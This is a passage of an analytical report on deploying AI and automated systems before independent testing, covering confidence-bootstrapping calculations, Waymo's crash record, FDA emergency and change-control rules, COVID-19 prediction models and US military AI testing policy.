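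Bishop, Strigini and colleagues have expressed the idea behind staged use mathematically and call it "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the assessor calculates a cautious lower limit on the chance that the system will run without failure for a fixed period. The organisation expands use only as far as that limit allows, and each safe period supports a longer one.

In a simple version, the assessor starts with a probability θ that the model has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, it fails with some unknown probability p per use. After n uses without a failure, the chance that the next m uses also go well is

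[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The assessor doesn't know p, so they use the value that gives the highest chance of failure in the next stage. A model that fails often would already have failed, and one that fails very rarely will probably survive the next stage too, so the worst case lies between them. If θ is 90 percent, 10 out of 100 models are faulty. When the next stage is as long as the last, the worst case is that about 5 of the 10 survive the first stage and about half of those 5 fail in the second, giving about 2.5 failures among the 95 surviving models.

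| Length of the next stage | Chance of no failure, starting 50% confident | Starting 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the record so far | At least 97% | At least 99.6% |
| As long as the record so far | At least 83% | At least 97% |
| Ten times the record so far | At least 60% | At least 93% |

These figures are the same whether the record covers 1,000 uses or a million. They are a reason to expand gradually, since a tenfold increase carries far more risk than a 10 percent one. They are also better than the even odds that Littlewood and Strigini found for someone who starts with no opinion, but the improvement comes entirely from θ, which needs its own evidence.

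It is hard to defend the assumption that a learned model is free of faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* notes that automated cars have already had fatal software failures, so it assumes a failure rate above zero and aims for "safe enough" instead of perfect. The table still works approximately if θ is the chance that failures are too rare to matter over the period in question.

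Evidence from safe use in one setting still supports use in a new one, but less strongly. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* gives an example in which 500 safe scenarios in the old setting raised confidence in a vehicle's safety in the new setting before it had driven there. Further scenarios in the new setting then raised that confidence faster than further scenarios in the old one.

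### The driving record to 2026

Waymo's robotaxis are the largest published example of staged use. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the company had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo has compared their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

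| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval, about 9 crashes, would be 85 percent below the human figure.

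Waymo did the calculation itself, so it isn't independent. But it is easier to check than most developers' claims, because the crash counts come from reports that US regulators require and Waymo publishes the underlying data. Journals have also reviewed the method.

The comparison with human drivers makes Waymo look better in some ways and worse in others. The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so it represents ordinary traffic. A sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard, but Waymo says nobody has the mileage figures needed for that comparison. The company adjusts for which parts of a city its cars use but not for the time of day. It also leaves a crash out of the serious category if it can't obtain the police report in time. However, it doesn't correct the human figures for unreported serious crashes, which makes human drivers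 look safer than they are.

Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. It had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars cause much less injury than the traffic around them. They are weaker evidence about deaths alone, which the headline figures combine with serious injuries. Kalra and Paddock's minimum for deaths was 275 million miles without a fatality, slightly more than Waymo's total.

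The record also gives limited support to using a system first and testing it later. Waymo says it uses a separate safety case to judge whether a version is ready before release, then checks that judgment against the crash record. Other companies' trials went worse. The self-driving car in the Tempe accident was also being tested on public roads, with an operator behind the wheel.

### Emergencies and COVID-19 models

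Delay can do more harm in an emergency, and US law allows for that. The FDA can grant an emergency use authorisation if it is reasonable to believe that a product may be effective, if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and if no adequate approved alternative is available. A normal drug approval requires substantial evidence that the drug works.

The authorisation is temporary, and the FDA can withdraw it. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation in June, after better evidence suggested the drug was unlikely to help. Doctors could stop prescribing it at once, but patients who had already taken it had been exposed to its risks.

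Researchers proposed hundreds of prediction models for COVID-19, most with poor evidence. Wynants and colleagues reviewed them in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Their last update, in 2022, covered 606 models that predicted patients' outcomes, counting repeat tests of existing models separately. They rated 545 at high risk of bias, most often because the samples were too small, and 29 at low risk. A high risk of bias means the study can't show whether the model works, so some of the 545 may have been useful.

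Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, examined 62 studies of models that analyse chest images and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some developers had used X-rays of young children as the comparison group for adults with COVID-19, so a model could score well just by telling children from adults.

The case for immediate use depends on how likely the model is to work. Suppose a good model prevents ten deaths a month in a hospital and a bad one causes two. Immediate use saves lives on average if the chance that the model is good exceeds 1 in 6. If only 1 in 20 hastily built models is good, immediate use causes an average of 1.4 additional deaths a month.

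Systems adopted hastily sometimes work tolerably well. Hospitals used Epic's deterioration score on COVID-19 patients before anyone had published a test of it on such patients. When researchers at Michigan tested it on 392 of them, it had an area under the curve of 0.79, which is useful though far from perfect. The test also shows that an emergency can make testing quicker, because cases arrive fast. A hospital full of COVID-19 patients could run a model for a few weeks without showing clinicians its output, and learn more than a hospital with few cases would in a year.

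### The US military's case for speed

In January 2026 the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy under the department's new name (Department of War (2026)). In it he describes military AI as a race and asks leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not written into law. It also calls for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release.

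An army that waits for perfect evidence before using a system may lose soldiers to an enemy that acts sooner. Patriot's success against ballistic missiles shows that automation can save lives. But the strategy doesn't estimate the risk of waiting or the risk of fielding a system too early, so a commander can't use it to decide which systems are worth fielding early.

The main rules for autonomous weapons are stricter. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons whose targets an operator selects. It requires "rigorous hardware and software V&V and realistic system developmental and operational T&E" (verification and validation, and test and evaluation), however the department buys the weapon.

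Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Before use, the officials must confirm that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do. Supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks by firing at equipment, such as incoming missiles, don't need this review. Patriot seems to fit that exemption, though the testing rules would still cover it.

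The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's section on testing, but a waiver still weakens the protection because it removes the officials who would check that the tests took place. The new board could weaken the protection further, since the directive is a policy and not a law. However, the strategy doesn't mention the directive, and it is unclear how the two fit together.

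Few outsiders can tell how strictly the department applies the review. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). That could mean no weapon had met the criteria for review, or that some had received waivers. Congress has since required the department to report each waiver within 30 days, including the reason for the waiver and how long it is expected to last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

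The 2023 directive may soon change or may already have changed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The 2023 version applies only to weapon systems, which could leave out some tools that only recommend targets. CSIS argues for a wider definition that treats the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

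Critics answer that untested weapons endanger the side that uses them. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risk to US troops and allies from a revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". The Patriot shootings only partly support his point, because tests had already found the fault involved.

A second problem is that early use teaches little if nobody watches the results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage,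 so these answers may improve. The division that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

A memorandum on weapons against drones sets out a more careful way to act quickly. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and should use interim or time-limited approvals when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. They can also reuse earlier test data and need not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use. This reduces delay but keeps the initial test. However, officials must explain any refusal in writing, which could push them to approve systems on weak evidence.

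### Updates approved in advance

Testing in use often leads to changes in the model, and after each change the organisation has to decide whether to test again. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that changes through machine learning to be tested and evaluated again (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A department that wants new models within 30 days would have to do this very quickly.

The FDA has a different solution for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release any update the plan covers without applying again. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

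For example, the maker of a sepsis model could plan to retrain it every year on recent patients and release the new version only if it catches at least 80 percent of cases in a fresh set of records. Extending the model from adults to children would probably fall outside the plan and need a new application.

A plan of this kind moves the FDA's review earlier, so the FDA sees the pass mark before the manufacturer knows the result. But the manufacturer still runs the test, and if it tries 20 versions on the same records and releases the best, part of that version's score will be luck. If the pass mark lets each update detect up to 1 percentage point fewer cases than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate by 10 points without breaking the plan, unless the plan also sets a fixed minimum.

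### Conditions for use before testing

An organisation can defensibly use a system before it has been independently tested if a single failure would be tolerable, someone will notice it quickly, and the organisation can stop or reverse the action. It also needs some evidence that the model is at least as good as current practice, such as results from a silent run, in which the model makes recommendations but nobody acts on them. Without that evidence, the organisation can't claim that delay harms people.

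| Use of the model | When a failure shows | Can anyone reverse it? | Start before an independent test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sepsis alerts, with nurses' usual checks unchanged | Within days | Mostly, because staff can ignore or switch off the alerts | Yes, after a silent run |
| Weld labels on a water pipe that gets a pressure test before service | At the pressure test | Yes, by repair | Yes, at one site first |
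| Weld labels on a gas main with no other inspection | Perhaps after years | No | No |
| Navigation near an artery during surgery | At once, but too late | No | No |
| Missile defence with friendly aircraft nearby | At once, but too late | No | Only under attack, if holding fire is likely to cost more lives |

The last row is the hardest case, because people can die whether the commander acts or waits. The commander needs an estimate of both risks, and can reduce the risk of acting by switching the system to manual control when no missiles are expected.

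People who bear the risk should know about it and, where possible, be able to refuse. A hospital can tell patients that it is trying a new model, but a car company can't get consent from every cyclist its cars will pass. When consent is impossible, someone who doesn't profit from the release, such as a regulator, should decide whether to allow it.

The person who watches the results needs the authority to stop the model without asking whoever promoted it. Permission to use the model should also expire on a set date unless the organisation shows what it has learned. Otherwise a temporary release can become permanent because nobody gets round to testing it.
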